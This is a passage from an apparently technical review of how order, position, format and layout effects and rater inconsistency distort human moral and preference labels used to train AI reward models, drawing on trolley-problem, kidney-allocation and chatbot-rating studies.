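The structural explanation fits another experiment by Mihailov and colleagues less well. A toy train or truck threatens five teacups, and someone can save them by diverting the train towards one cup or by throwing one cup at the truck. The causal structure matches Switch and Push, but carry-over ran in both directions. People approved less of diverting the train after the throwing case (by 0.45 standard deviations) and more of throwing a cup after the diverting case (by 0.27). When the researchers asked whether the act broke a household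 rule against breaking cups, they found no order effect. The version of Push that saves nobody also seems hard for the structural explanation to account for, since it keeps the causal path from the push to the death.

*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,023 people, nearly all of them laypeople, decided pairs of life-or-death legal cases. Again, the order affected verdicts on only one case in each pair, but some of those verdicts became less like the verdict on the preceding case. A developer therefore can't assume that carry-over makes neighbouring labels more alike, or remove its effect with a standard correction.

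Wiegmann and Okan found that people who only read Push rated Switch about as low as people who had judged Push, so letting raters skip a difficult case won't stop it from affecting the next one. They also found that a case about killing a patient for his organs lowered the ratings of Switch, though less than Push did. Grouping similar prompts together is probably the arrangement most prone to carry-over, though it may save raters time.

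All of these experiments asked for verdicts on acts. Carry-over from one case to the next might be weaker when raters compare two answers, because a rater whom the last case made stricter may mark both answers down equally and still make the same choice. But if the last case made her think about killing, she may favour whichever answer condemns it, which could change her choice.

### Philosophers as raters

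Moral philosophers know the trolley cases well and have practice in applying principles consistently, so comparing them with other people is a good test of whether expertise protects against carry-over. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. The study used trolley cases, cases about moral luck, such as drunk driving that does or doesn't kill someone, and cases that contrast doing harm with allowing it. The order effects were similar in size in all three groups.

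Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) designed their follow-up, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, to try to give expertise the best chance of reducing bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors who specialised in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two trolley cases in random order on a seven-point scale. The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and think about how they would respond to variants of the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

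The philosophers were no less susceptible to order than the other academics. The instructions and the delay didn't reduce the effect, and it was no smaller among participants who said they knew the trolley problem, had held a stable opinion before the study, or were experts on the issue. Participants assessed their own expertise, and the delay was only fifteen seconds, so the study doesn't rule out that longer deliberation would help. But it gives developers little reason to expect that hiring ethicists or adding a pause would prevent carry-over.

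The order of cases may also affect the general principles people endorse afterwards. In the 2012 study, it influenced philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, but not their endorsement of a principle about acts and omissions. Non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern. The researchers called this evidence tentative. Still, developers who collect written principles as well as verdicts would do well to vary which cases raters see before stating their principles.

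### The answer that comes first

Statisticians have long allowed for position bias in taste tests, where a drink may win because people tasted it first. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, treat it the same way as home advantage in sport. But there are few measurements of how often position bias affects people comparing AI answers.

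In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 language models, with the answers in both orders, and estimated a separate position bias for each model. For the human comparisons, they used the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, which has no term for position, so the paper gives no estimate of human position bias. The figures for language models can't stand in for it, because people's bias may be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

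Developers can measure position bias in their own data. If they place the answers at random, the first answer should win about half the time. With 1,000 independent comparisons, a win rate outside roughly 47% to 53% suggests bias. The margin should be wider if each rater makes many comparisons.

Individual raters are worth checking too, because an overall share of 55% could mean that everyone leans slightly towards the first answer, or that one rater in ten always clicks on it and the rest have no bias. In the second case, the developer should look at the biased raters' work before correcting everyone else's.

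Some reward models take two answers as input and choose between them, rather than scoring each separately. These models can have a position bias of their own, so that their choice changes when the answers swap places. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) shuffle the answers while training such a model and report that this greatly reduces the bias. They also run the trained model in both orders, giving an answer a reward of 1 if it wins both times, ½ if it wins once and 0 if it loses both times. Neither step corrects the human labels. If raters favoured whichever answer was on the left of their screens, those choices remain in the data.

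### Adding position to the formula

The Bradley-Terry model needs only one more number to represent position bias. Let $r_1$ be the score of the answer in first place and $r_2$ the score of the other. Then

$$P(\text{first chosen}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2 + d).$$

Raters favour the first answer if $d$ is positive and the second if it is negative. Davidson and Beaver proposed this model in 1977. Butler and Whelan write it with a factor $\gamma$ that multiplies the odds of the first option, so $d$ is the logarithm of $\gamma$.

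Suppose answer A's score is 0.5 higher than B's, and $d = 1$. With a bias this strong, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, the first of two equally good answers would win 73% of the time. When A comes first, it wins with probability $\sigma(0.5 + 1)$, or 82%. When A comes second, it wins with probability $\sigma(0.5 - 1)$, or 38%. If each answer comes first half the time, A wins about 60% of all comparisons. A developer who ignores position and fits the ordinary formula estimates the gap as $\log(0.598/0.402)$, or about 0.40, instead of 0.5.

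Balanced placement therefore keeps the better answer, A, ahead however strong the bias is, because A wins more often from first place than B does. But it makes A's lead look smaller, and a very strong bias can leave little of that lead. With $d = 3$, the fitted gap is only 0.09.

Balanced placement also distorts some gaps more than others. With $d = 1$, a true gap of 1.5 shrinks to 1.23 and a true gap of 3 shrinks to 2.61. Suppose A is 1.5 points ahead of B, and B is 1.5 points ahead of C. The two shrunken gaps add up to 2.45, but the comparison between A and C implies 2.61, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly. Cai and colleagues show that this is a general problem with averaging over the two orders.

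Estimating $d$ avoids the problem. In the first example, the log odds of choosing A are 1.5 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. Their average is 0.5, the true gap, and half their difference is 1, the true $d$. The same method works for raters who choose A 73% of the time when it is on the left and 55% when it is on the right. The ordinary formula can't fit both figures, but a gap of 0.60 with a $d$ of 0.40 does.

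Unbalanced placement does much more damage. Suppose a company compares its new chatbot with its old one and always puts the new chatbot's answer first. If the new answers are really 0.5 points worse and $d = 1$, the fitted gap is $-0.5 + 1 = 0.5$ in their favour, and the new chatbot wins 62% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices will tend to reward whatever distinguishes the new chatbot's answers, such as greater length or more bullet points.

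Collecting more data of the same kind won't separate quality from position, because adding $d$ to the score of every new answer and removing the order term gives exactly the same probabilities. Showing some pairs in both orders fixes this. Cai and colleagues prove that certain loops of comparisons are also enough, such as showing A first against B, B first against C, and C first against A. Adding the log odds of the first answer winning in these three comparisons cancels the scores and leaves $3d$.

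With a single $d$, position has the same effect on every answer. That might be wrong if, say, raters lose patience with long answers in second place. Butler and Whelan describe a more flexible version that gives each option one strength for first place and another for second, but it has about twice as many parameters to estimate.

### What randomising, counterbalancing and spacing can do

Randomising which answer comes first breaks the link between an answer's source and its position, but only on average. If ten raters compare the same pair, there is about a one-in-three chance that one of the two answers will come first at least seven times. With $d = 1$, a seven-to-three split makes two equally good answers look 0.37 points apart. Counterbalancing removes this error by putting each answer first exactly five times. The estimated gaps between answers still shrink, so the developer should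 record the placement and include $d$ in the model.

Randomising the order of cases is less effective. It stops one case from always following another, but the carry-over stays in the data as extra variation between raters. Suppose half the raters see the Karl cases starting with Switch and half starting with Push. Combining the two groups increases the variance of the Switch ratings by about 23%, so the developer needs about 23% more raters for the same precision.

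More raters won't correct the average, however, because the errors don't cancel. Carry-over lowers ratings of Switch in one order and doesn't raise them in the other. Across the two sequences, agreement with diverting the train averages 50%, compared with 68% among people who judged it first and 85% in the small group who judged it alone. A reward model trained on the combined verdicts would treat a fairly clear majority view as an even split.

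Counterbalancing the cases has the same limitation, but it makes carry-over easier to measure. With four cases, a developer can divide raters equally among the orders 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2. Each case then appears once in every position and once directly after every other case. If the developer stores the order with each judgment, they can compare the verdicts on case 3 when it came after case 4 with those when it came first.

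Spacing means putting unrelated material between similar cases. The experiments with upsetting stories suggest that unrelated material does little harm itself, but they don't show how much of it is needed. The only sure way to prevent carry-over within a session is to give each rater a single case, which is expensive. A cheaper option is to randomise which case each rater sees first and use those first judgments as a benchmark for the rest. If each rater judges 20 cases, one judgment in 20 is free of carry-over from earlier cases. The developer can then identify which cases to move apart by looking for large gaps between these first judgments and later ones on the same case.

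## Choosing between ratings, comparisons and larger sets of options

Developers can ask raters to score each answer separately, choose between two, or rank a longer list. In experiments, these formats sometimes put the same answers in opposite orders. The orders would tend to match if every answer had one fixed score, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

### Why a rating and a choice can disagree

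In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated *preference reversals* with pairs of gambles. One gamble offered a high chance of a modest prize, and the other a low chance of a larger one. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. A common explanation is that the response scale changes how much weight an attribute gets. People asked to name a price start from the prize, because both are amounts of money, and don't adjust enough for the odds.

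Seeing options together can also change how much weight people give to each attribute. In 1996 Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the intact one, but people who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary. Psychologists call judging an option alone *separate evaluation* and judging options together *joint evaluation*.

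The same thing could happen with a chatbot's answers. Suppose answer A scores 5 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, while B scores 3 and 5. If accuracy makes up 70% of the verdict, A's total is 4.1 and B's is 3.6, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 62% of raters will choose A. If accuracy makes up half, the totals are 3.5 and 4.0, and 62% will choose B. The learned reward changes sign even though nobody has changed their mind about how accurate or warm the answers are. A cold tone is easy to notice in a single answer, but a missing fact may go unnoticed until another answer supplies it, so separate ratings might favour B and comparisons A. (If the weights also shift from pair to pair, the choices can form a cycle.)

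### Two dilemmas at once

Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2018), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right*, looked for a reversal in moral judgments using two railway cases. In *Divert*, flipping a switch sends a boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one worker instead of three. In *Drop*, flipping a switch drops a worker through a trapdoor in front of the boxcar, which kills him and saves five.

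The most direct test had 330 participants. One group rated how moral it would be to flip the switch in Divert, on a scale from 1 to 10, and another group did the same for Drop. Divert averaged 6.0 and Drop 5.0. A third group read that both emergencies were happening at once and rated in which case flipping the switch would be more moral, on a scale from −5 to 5. This group reversed the order, but favoured Drop only slightly, by an average of 0.45 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.87).

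The change was much larger when the researchers asked for choices. In an experiment with 300 people, 75.5% of those who read only Divert said they would flip the switch, compared with 41% of those who read only Drop. When both emergencies happened at once and there was time to flip only one switch, 45% chose Drop, 18% chose Divert and 37% did nothing. The pattern was similar in two repetitions, one of which asked what participants *should* do rather than what they *would* do.

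Barak-Corren and colleagues think that joint evaluation makes people look for a principle they can put into words. "Save the most lives" favours Drop, and "do no harm" favours doing nothing. Only the doctrine of double effect favours Divert, and people seldom come up with it themselves. The researchers also asked the 62 people who did nothing in the two repetitions what they would choose if doing nothing weren't available. Most (37) chose Drop and 20 chose Divert, although a general reluctance to use people as means would favour Divert.

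Joint evaluation also changed the facts. For someone who reads Divert alone, flipping the switch saves everyone except the worker on the side track. When both emergencies happen at once, diverting the boxcar means leaving five other people to die. Part of the shift away from Divert may therefore be a sensible response to a different situation. Comparing two chatbot answers doesn't have this problem, because adding answer B doesn't change what answer A would do for the user.

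*Dirty Work, Clean Hands* reports a related pattern for people who cause harm through others instead of directly. Indirectness affected moral judgments when participants evaluated cases separately, which favoured intuition, but not when they evaluated them jointly, which favoured reflection. Both studies suggest that comparisons give more weight to considerations that raters can easily defend, such as the amount of harm.

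### Adding a third answer

Some interfaces show raters more than two answers, and the extra ones can influence the choice between the others. Suppose A is correct but curt, B is warm but contains a small mistake, and a developer adds C, which is as warm as B but contains a worse mistake. C is a *decoy* because it is plainly worse than B but not plainly worse than A, which gives raters a reason to choose B. In a *compromise effect*, an option gains support because the added one puts it in the middle, like the medium coffee on the café menu. Neither effect always occurs. Divert was the middle option in lives saved but the least popular of the three.

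The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to a set of options $S$ is

$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{\sum_{X \in S} e^{r_X}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(B \mid S)} = e^{r_A - r_B}.$$

The ratio on the right stays the same whatever else is in $S$. This is Luce's choice axiom again, also known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If raters choose A twice as often as B when these are the only answers, they must still do so when C is added, however many of them prefer C.

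The philosopher Peter Unger predicted that extra options would make people more willing to sacrifice someone in a case like Push. Wiegmann and Meyer (2015) tested this in *When killing the heavy man seems right* and found no significant effect with Unger's own text. However, 83% of participants already chose the sacrifice when the only alternative was to do nothing, which left little room for an increase.

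They then wrote a version in which a runaway train threatens nine workers. With two options, 46 people chose to push the heavy man and 36 chose to do nothing. Another group had four more options, which would save the nine by killing between two and five others. In that group, 45 chose to push, 15 did nothing, and 26 picked one of the extra options. The ratio of pushing to doing nothing rose from 1.3 to 3, so the gap between the two scores in the formula rose from 0.25 to 1.10.

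This violates the axiom, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about pushing. Someone who thinks pushing is wrong but diverting a train is acceptable will do nothing when she has two options and divert the train when she has six. The totals fit this explanation well, since the share who pushed barely changed, from 56% to 52%, while the share who did nothing fell from 44% to 17% and 30% chose one of the extra options.

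A third experiment gives better evidence that the extra options affected views about pushing itself. Of the people who judged the two-option case first, 29% said Carl should push, compared with 74% of those who had just judged the six-option case. Both groups judged the same two options, so a more attractive alternative can't explain the difference. Some participants may just have wanted to be consistent with their earlier answer, but the extra options would still have changed that answer.

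In *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020) later ran a similar test with both moral philosophers and lay people. The added options raised ratings of pushing, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than the lay people. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) still describe the question of philosophers' expertise as "anything but settled".

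Purely pairwise data can't reveal a violation of this axiom, because raters never see more than two options at once. A million comparisons among A, B and C could reveal a cycle, but they can't show how raters choose between A and B when C is also available. If raters rank four answers at once and the developer splits each ranking into six comparisons, any influence of the other two answers on a comparison remains in the data but becomes hidden context.

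To measure that influence, a developer can show A and B alone to a random half of the raters and ask the other half to rank A, B and C. Ranking is better than picking only the best option because it records which of A and B a rater prefers even if she likes C most. The developer can then distinguish a real change of preference from the pattern in the six-option experiment.

### Details of the situation

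The format is only one of many features of a task that can change a moral verdict. Klenk (2021), in *The Influence of Situational Factors in Sacrificial Dilemmas on Utilitarian Moral Judgments*, reviewed 53 articles about dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. He looked at details of the case and conditions of the experiment that don't change which option serves the greater good. On average they shifted verdicts by 0.40 standard deviations, or 0.36 after he removed nine outliers. These are some of the effects that more than one study measured:

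| What changes | Support for the sacrifice | Size of effect | Studies | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sacrifice takes personal force, such as a push | Lower | 1.27 | 4 | 663 |
| The participant is close to the people in danger | Higher | 0.59 | 5 | 997 |
| The dilemma is in a foreign language | Higher | 0.39 | 9 | 2,033 |
| The question is what the participant would do, not what is acceptable | Higher | 0.36 | 2 | 760 |
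| The participant is under time pressure | Lower | 0.35 | 3 | 1,358 |
| The participant has another mental task to do | Lower | 0.34 | 6 | 1,218 |

A reward model can account for a push because the text of the case mentions it, but a rater's deadline or native language is usually hidden context. The foreign-language effect is especially relevant to companies whose raters work in their second language. By the conversion used earlier for framing effects, an effect of 0.39 is the difference between 59% and 41% support.

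These figures are probably too high. Klenk found signs of publication bias, and the pooled effect isn't corrected for it. Some of the largest effects come from tiny studies, including one of 1.79 for serotonin levels, based on 24 people. In 37 of the 53 articles, the researchers either found the effects only in dilemmas like Push or tested no other kind of dilemma. The review is therefore useful for identifying what to keep constant during labelling, but not for estimating how much each factor matters there.

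### Ratings and comparisons of the same AI answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons of the same answers, generated with Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Raters scored single answers from 1 to 7. Separately, raters compared pairs and could call the two answers equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4.

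The two formats gave the same result for only 41% of 500 pairs. In most of the disagreements (45% of all pairs), one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in the remaining 14%.

Even that 14% can't all be due to the format, because raters also disagree with one another when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked one rater's comparisons against the combined verdict of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and comparisons was 63.1%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since labels that combine several raters are less noisy, but they suggest that changing the format may have caused little more disagreement than changing the rater.

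The few examples of raters' explanations conflict, so they can't show which qualities each format favours. For one pair, raters who compared the answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, whereas raters who scored the denser answer on its own marked it down for its density. Elsewhere the paper describes a pair for which density helped in the ratings and accuracy mattered more in the comparison.

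The evaluation format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5-Turbo because human labels were too expensive. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people judged the results against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared the answers directly, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the answers separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0. With 553 prompts, a win rate is uncertain by about four points in either direction, so the ratings don't show that either method is better, while an evaluation that used only comparisons would have clearly favored training on comparisons.

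The formats also differ in how much usable data they produce. People judged the two options equal in 31% of pairs when they compared them directly, and gave them the same rating in 41%. Bansal and colleagues dropped tied comparisons before training because the standard loss requires a winner.

### One labelling task in five layouts

Layout can matter even when raters answer the same questions about the same material. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They gave everyone the same definitions and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. One layout put both labels on a single screen. Two others put them on consecutive screens, in opposite orders. In the remaining two, raters went through all their tweets for one label, then went through them again for the other.

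The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Raters marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech in that layout, compared with 33.5% when they went through all the tweets for hate speech first. The share marked as offensive language ranged from 51.6% to 59.0% across layouts. In the layouts with two passes, each label was less common when it came second, possibly because of fatigue. Kern and colleagues suspect the single screen is the most common layout in practice, since it takes the fewest clicks.

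They then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each layout and tested it on labels from all five. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on tweets with a label and on tweets without it, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The layout therefore affected the labels and, to a modest degree, the models. But the classifiers did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, so they didn't seem to learn to classify hate speech differently from each layout.

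How much such a shift matters depends on how the developer uses the labels. The rise from 26.8% to 33.5% is 0.32 in log odds, and penalties based on how likely an answer is to count as hateful move by about that much. A shift that affects two answers equally cancels out if the developer uses the labels only to decide which answer is worse.

### What suits moral judgments

Separate verdicts let a rater reject every option, which is a big advantage for moral questions. The trolley experiments suggest how much this can matter. When Wiegmann and Meyer told people to choose between pushing the man and doing nothing, 56% chose pushing. When they described pushing as the only way to save the workers and asked whether Carl should do it, 29% of those who judged this case first said yes. These figures come from different experiments, but a 27-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. Separate verdicts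 also resemble ordinary use, since most people who consult a chatbot read one answer at a time.

Comparisons make omissions visible and cancel out some differences in how strict raters are. *Joint evaluation as a real-world tool for managing emotional assessments of morality* (2011) recommends joint evaluation to manage emotional reactions, which can lead to ethical failures that a more deliberate process would avoid. This argument is weaker for training data than it looks. In the railway experiments, joint evaluation reduced support for the option that fits the doctrine of double effect, which many ethicists take seriously although most people can't articulate it. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the doctrine is right, and developers shouldn't settle that question unknowingly when they choose a labelling format.

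Larger sets save reading time, because each answer counts in several comparisons. Their main risk for moral judgments is that a terrible answer makes a mediocre one look good. Drawing the sets at random keeps an answer from always appearing beside the same terrible one, but it doesn't help if the language model often produces the same kind of terrible answer.

A sensible default is to ask raters to compare two answers and also to say whether each is acceptable on its own. This adds only two clicks. Half the raters should answer the acceptability questions first, since either judgment could influence the other.

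## Measuring how often raters contradict themselves

People sometimes give different answers when asked the same question twice. A developer needs to know how often this happens before claiming that a new wording changed raters' answers or that their preferences form a cycle.

### From repeats to an error rate

Suppose a rater has a usual answer to a comparison but gives the other answer with probability $e$, her *error rate*. ("Error" here only means a departure from her usual answer, which may not be the better one.) She contradicts herself on a repeat if she gives her usual answer and then the other, or the other and then her usual one. Each sequence has probability $e(1-e)$, so the chance of disagreement is

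$$D = 2e(1-e).$$

An error rate of 0.1 leads to disagreement on 18% of repeats, and an error rate of 0.2 to disagreement on 32%. A rater who tosses a coin has an error rate of 0.5 and disagrees with herself half the time, which is the maximum. To work backwards from a measured disagreement rate, the developer calculates

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2D}}{2}.$$

The same error rate can be used to predict how many cycles will occur by chance. If a rater has a fixed ranking of three answers and gets each comparison wrong with probability $e$, she produces a cycle with probability $e(1-e)$, which is half of $D$. With an error rate of 0.1, 9% of her triples will be cyclic.

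The formula assumes that the two errors are independent, but they aren't when a rater remembers her first answer. If a rater with a 20% error rate remembers and repeats her first answer half the time, her disagreement rate falls from 32% to 16%. The formula then gives an error rate of about 9%, less than half the true rate.

Repeating comparisons in the same order can also miss position bias. Take the earlier example in which answer A is 0.5 points better than B and the first answer gets a bonus of 1. If each answer comes first in half the comparisons and the repeats keep the same order, raters contradict themselves 38% of the time. If the repeats swap the answers, the figure rises to 58%. Same-order repeats measure noise, while swapped repeats measure both noise and position bias, so it is useful to have some of each.

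### Kidney patients over two weeks

The best measurements for moral comparisons come from studies of kidney allocation. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, each patient had five characteristics, including expected years of life gained, years on the waiting list and number of elderly dependents. Participants made 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

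Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. To make the repeats harder to recognise, the researchers shuffled the order of the characteristics and randomly swapped which patient was on the left. Of the 82 people recruited, they analysed the 52 who answered at least half the questions.

In three of the repeated comparisons, nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and participants departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time. In the three that divided opinion, the rate was 12% to 14%. A smaller experiment with 19 participants had one comparison that divided opinion to a similar extent, with a rate of 10%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18% for controversial cases, but the rates in its tables for these four comparisons are all between 10% and 14%. Only five of the 52 participants in the larger experiment never departed from their usual answers.

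Repeating questions also lets a developer tell whether a close vote comes from people who disagree with each other or from people who can't decide. Asking each person once could give the same split in both cases. In one comparison, 53% of all choices went to one patient and 47% to the other. If every participant had been choosing almost at random, they would have departed from their usual answers about 40% of the time. They did so only 14% of the time, so most of the split came from people with different but fairly steady views.

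Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason participants departed from their usual choices. In all three controversial comparisons, they took longer over these answers than over their usual ones. In one comparison, the averages were 13.7 and 9.1 seconds. A pop-up window also asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

Close choices explain inconsistency better than the number of differences between the patients does. Boerstler and his co-authors fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. In the controversial comparisons, participants with smaller gaps were less consistent (the correlation between gap and consistency was 0.43). One of the easy comparisons had five differences, as many as each of the controversial ones, and participants still gave their usual answer 99%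 of the time.

This is evidence for the Bradley-Terry model's prediction that people will be less consistent when the scores are close. It also means that a single error rate for a whole dataset can mislead, because the noise in easy comparisons is a poor guide to the noise in hard ones.

### Noise or a change of mind

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version of the experiment with eight characteristics per patient. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid responses in at least three of the five sessions, and the results cover only those 404. Sessions were about two days apart on average. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session.

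Depending on the comparison, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average. The share of repeats on which two answers disagree is a different measure. If everyone departed from their usual answer at the same rate, 6% would correspond to disagreement on 11% of repeats, and 20% to disagreement on 32%. But people differ. If half of them never departed from their usual answer and the other half did so 40% of the time, the average would still be 20%, but only 24% of repeats would disagree.

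Random guessing also produces a lower rate of self-contradiction than one might expect. If a participant answers by tossing a coin on each of six showings of a comparison, she will usually give one answer more often than the other, and that answer counts as her usual one. On average she departs from it only 34% of the time, so an average of 20% is more than halfway from perfect consistency to pure guessing.

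Participants were most consistent on the two comparisons in which seven characteristics favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. Across all six comparisons, consistency rose by about four percentage points for each extra point of difference between the patients' Bradley-Terry scores. Participants who weighed many characteristics were less consistent, and those who took longer were modestly less consistent.

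The researchers also wanted to know whether participants' priorities changed. They fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session and checked how often models from consecutive sessions made the same predictions. Then they divided participants at the median on both measures of stability:

| Answers to repeats | Models across sessions | Participants | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
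| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the characteristics they considered most important |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with a broader mix |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many characteristics, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many characteristics, but changed their weights considerably |

The last group may not have kept changing their minds, because a model fitted to 60 noisy choices will vary between sessions even if the person's priorities don't. Boerstler and colleagues tried to allow for this by simulating raters who followed a fixed rule. In their larger experiment, models from different sessions agreed on 89% of comparisons for the simulated raters and 80% for real participants. Models of two different people agreed on 73%. But the simulated raters never made a mistake, so ordinary slips could account for some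 or all of the nine-point gap between simulated and real raters.

Keswani and colleagues then trained an individual Bradley-Terry model on 80% of each participant's choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because even a model that always predicts a rater's usual answer will be wrong whenever she departs from it.

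Another result is harder to explain as random slips. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its predictions for the least stable group got worse as participants answered more questions. This decline was statistically significant in three of four tests and just missed significance in the fourth. A constant error rate would keep the predictions equally bad throughout, so some of these participants probably changed how they made decisions.

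A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on all participants' pooled choices made more errors in every group than the individual models did. The difference between the most and least stable groups shrank to five percentage points, largely because the pooled model did worse for everyone.

### Repeated judgments of AI answers

There is much less evidence on comparisons of AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs, or 68%.

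Agreement was 74% when the first verdict was "much better" (46 pairs) and 59% when it was "slightly better" (29 pairs). This fits the kidney results, but with so few pairs the difference could easily be chance. The scale also included "about the same", so a rater who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as disagreeing with herself even though she hadn't reversed her preference.

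The highest accuracy a reward model could reach on such data is above the 68% repeat agreement rate. If every mismatch were a reversal, 32% disagreement would imply that 20% of single judgments differ from the rater's usual answer, so a model that always predicted the usual answer would match the other 80%. Repeat agreement is lower because either of the two judgments can differ from the usual answer, whereas a reward model is tested against only one human judgment per pair.

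The study's reward model could still have considerable room to improve, even though its 72.8% accuracy on clear preferences is close to the 73.9% agreement on repeats. By the formula, that level of agreement implies an accuracy limit of about 85%, or more if some of the mismatches were ties.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response from the same chatbot differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. One rater scored a standard friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored an accurate explanation of whether people can bury a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game) at 89 and then at 15.

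These cases show that large contradictions happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for their size. The paper also reports score gaps of at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical prompts from PRISM. That 20% doesn't measure how often raters contradict themselves either, because the chatbot's responses differed in about half of those 136 pairs, and the rater may have had a good reason to score them differently.

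For the effect of wording, Ghafouri and his co-authors used the 100-point harm ratings in PluriHarms. They identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. 16.7% of the 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points, but the requests varied a great deal:

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm rating under each wording | Differences above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
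| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

The researchers attribute the large differences to wording, but PluriHarms never repeats an item word for word, so nobody knows how many raters would have moved by 30 points without a rewording. The averages suggest the number could be large. In the app pair, 22% of ratings moved by more than 30 points, but the average barely changed because the rises and falls cancelled out. In the reactor pair, a similar share moved that far, and the average fell by 15 points. Only the reactor pair shows the overall shift in one direction that a framing effect would normally produce.

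Whether the requests are equivalent is also debatable. One researcher judged this for all three pairs. Only one of the app requests says that the user won't exploit the weaknesses. One Goldman Sachs request asks about executives' degrees in general and the other asks about the chief executive's education, but the pair counts as equivalent because both requests are harmless.

A supplementary survey by the same researchers adds little. It had 15 participants and two pairs of requests, only one of which showed a statistically significant shift. About 13% of participants (two people) moved by at least 15 points on at least one pair, which is hard to reconcile with the reported average shift of 17.7 points.

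### No opinion, or one formed on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues trace such contradictions partly to *non-attitudes*, an idea from older survey research. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people's answers to several political questions were only weakly related to their own earlier answers. Many of them apparently had no stable opinion.

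Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference (Slovic, 1995) contains some information about what the rater cares about, because it rests on considerations that came to her mind.

In principle, a developer can tell them apart by repeating some questions with the same wording and others with a new one:

| Repeats with the same wording | Repeats with a new wording | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
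| Mostly agree | Mostly agree | A settled preference, or memory of the first answer |
| Mostly agree | Often disagree | A constructed preference that depends on the wording |
| Disagree about half the time | Disagree about half the time | A non-attitude, or a tie |

The last row could describe a rater who has thought carefully and finds both answers equally good, or one who has no view at all, because both contradict themselves equally often. Letting raters choose "equally good" or "no opinion" would help separate the two. In the kidney experiments, departure rates were well below those of a coin-tosser even when opinion was divided, so most of those answers reflected real attitudes.

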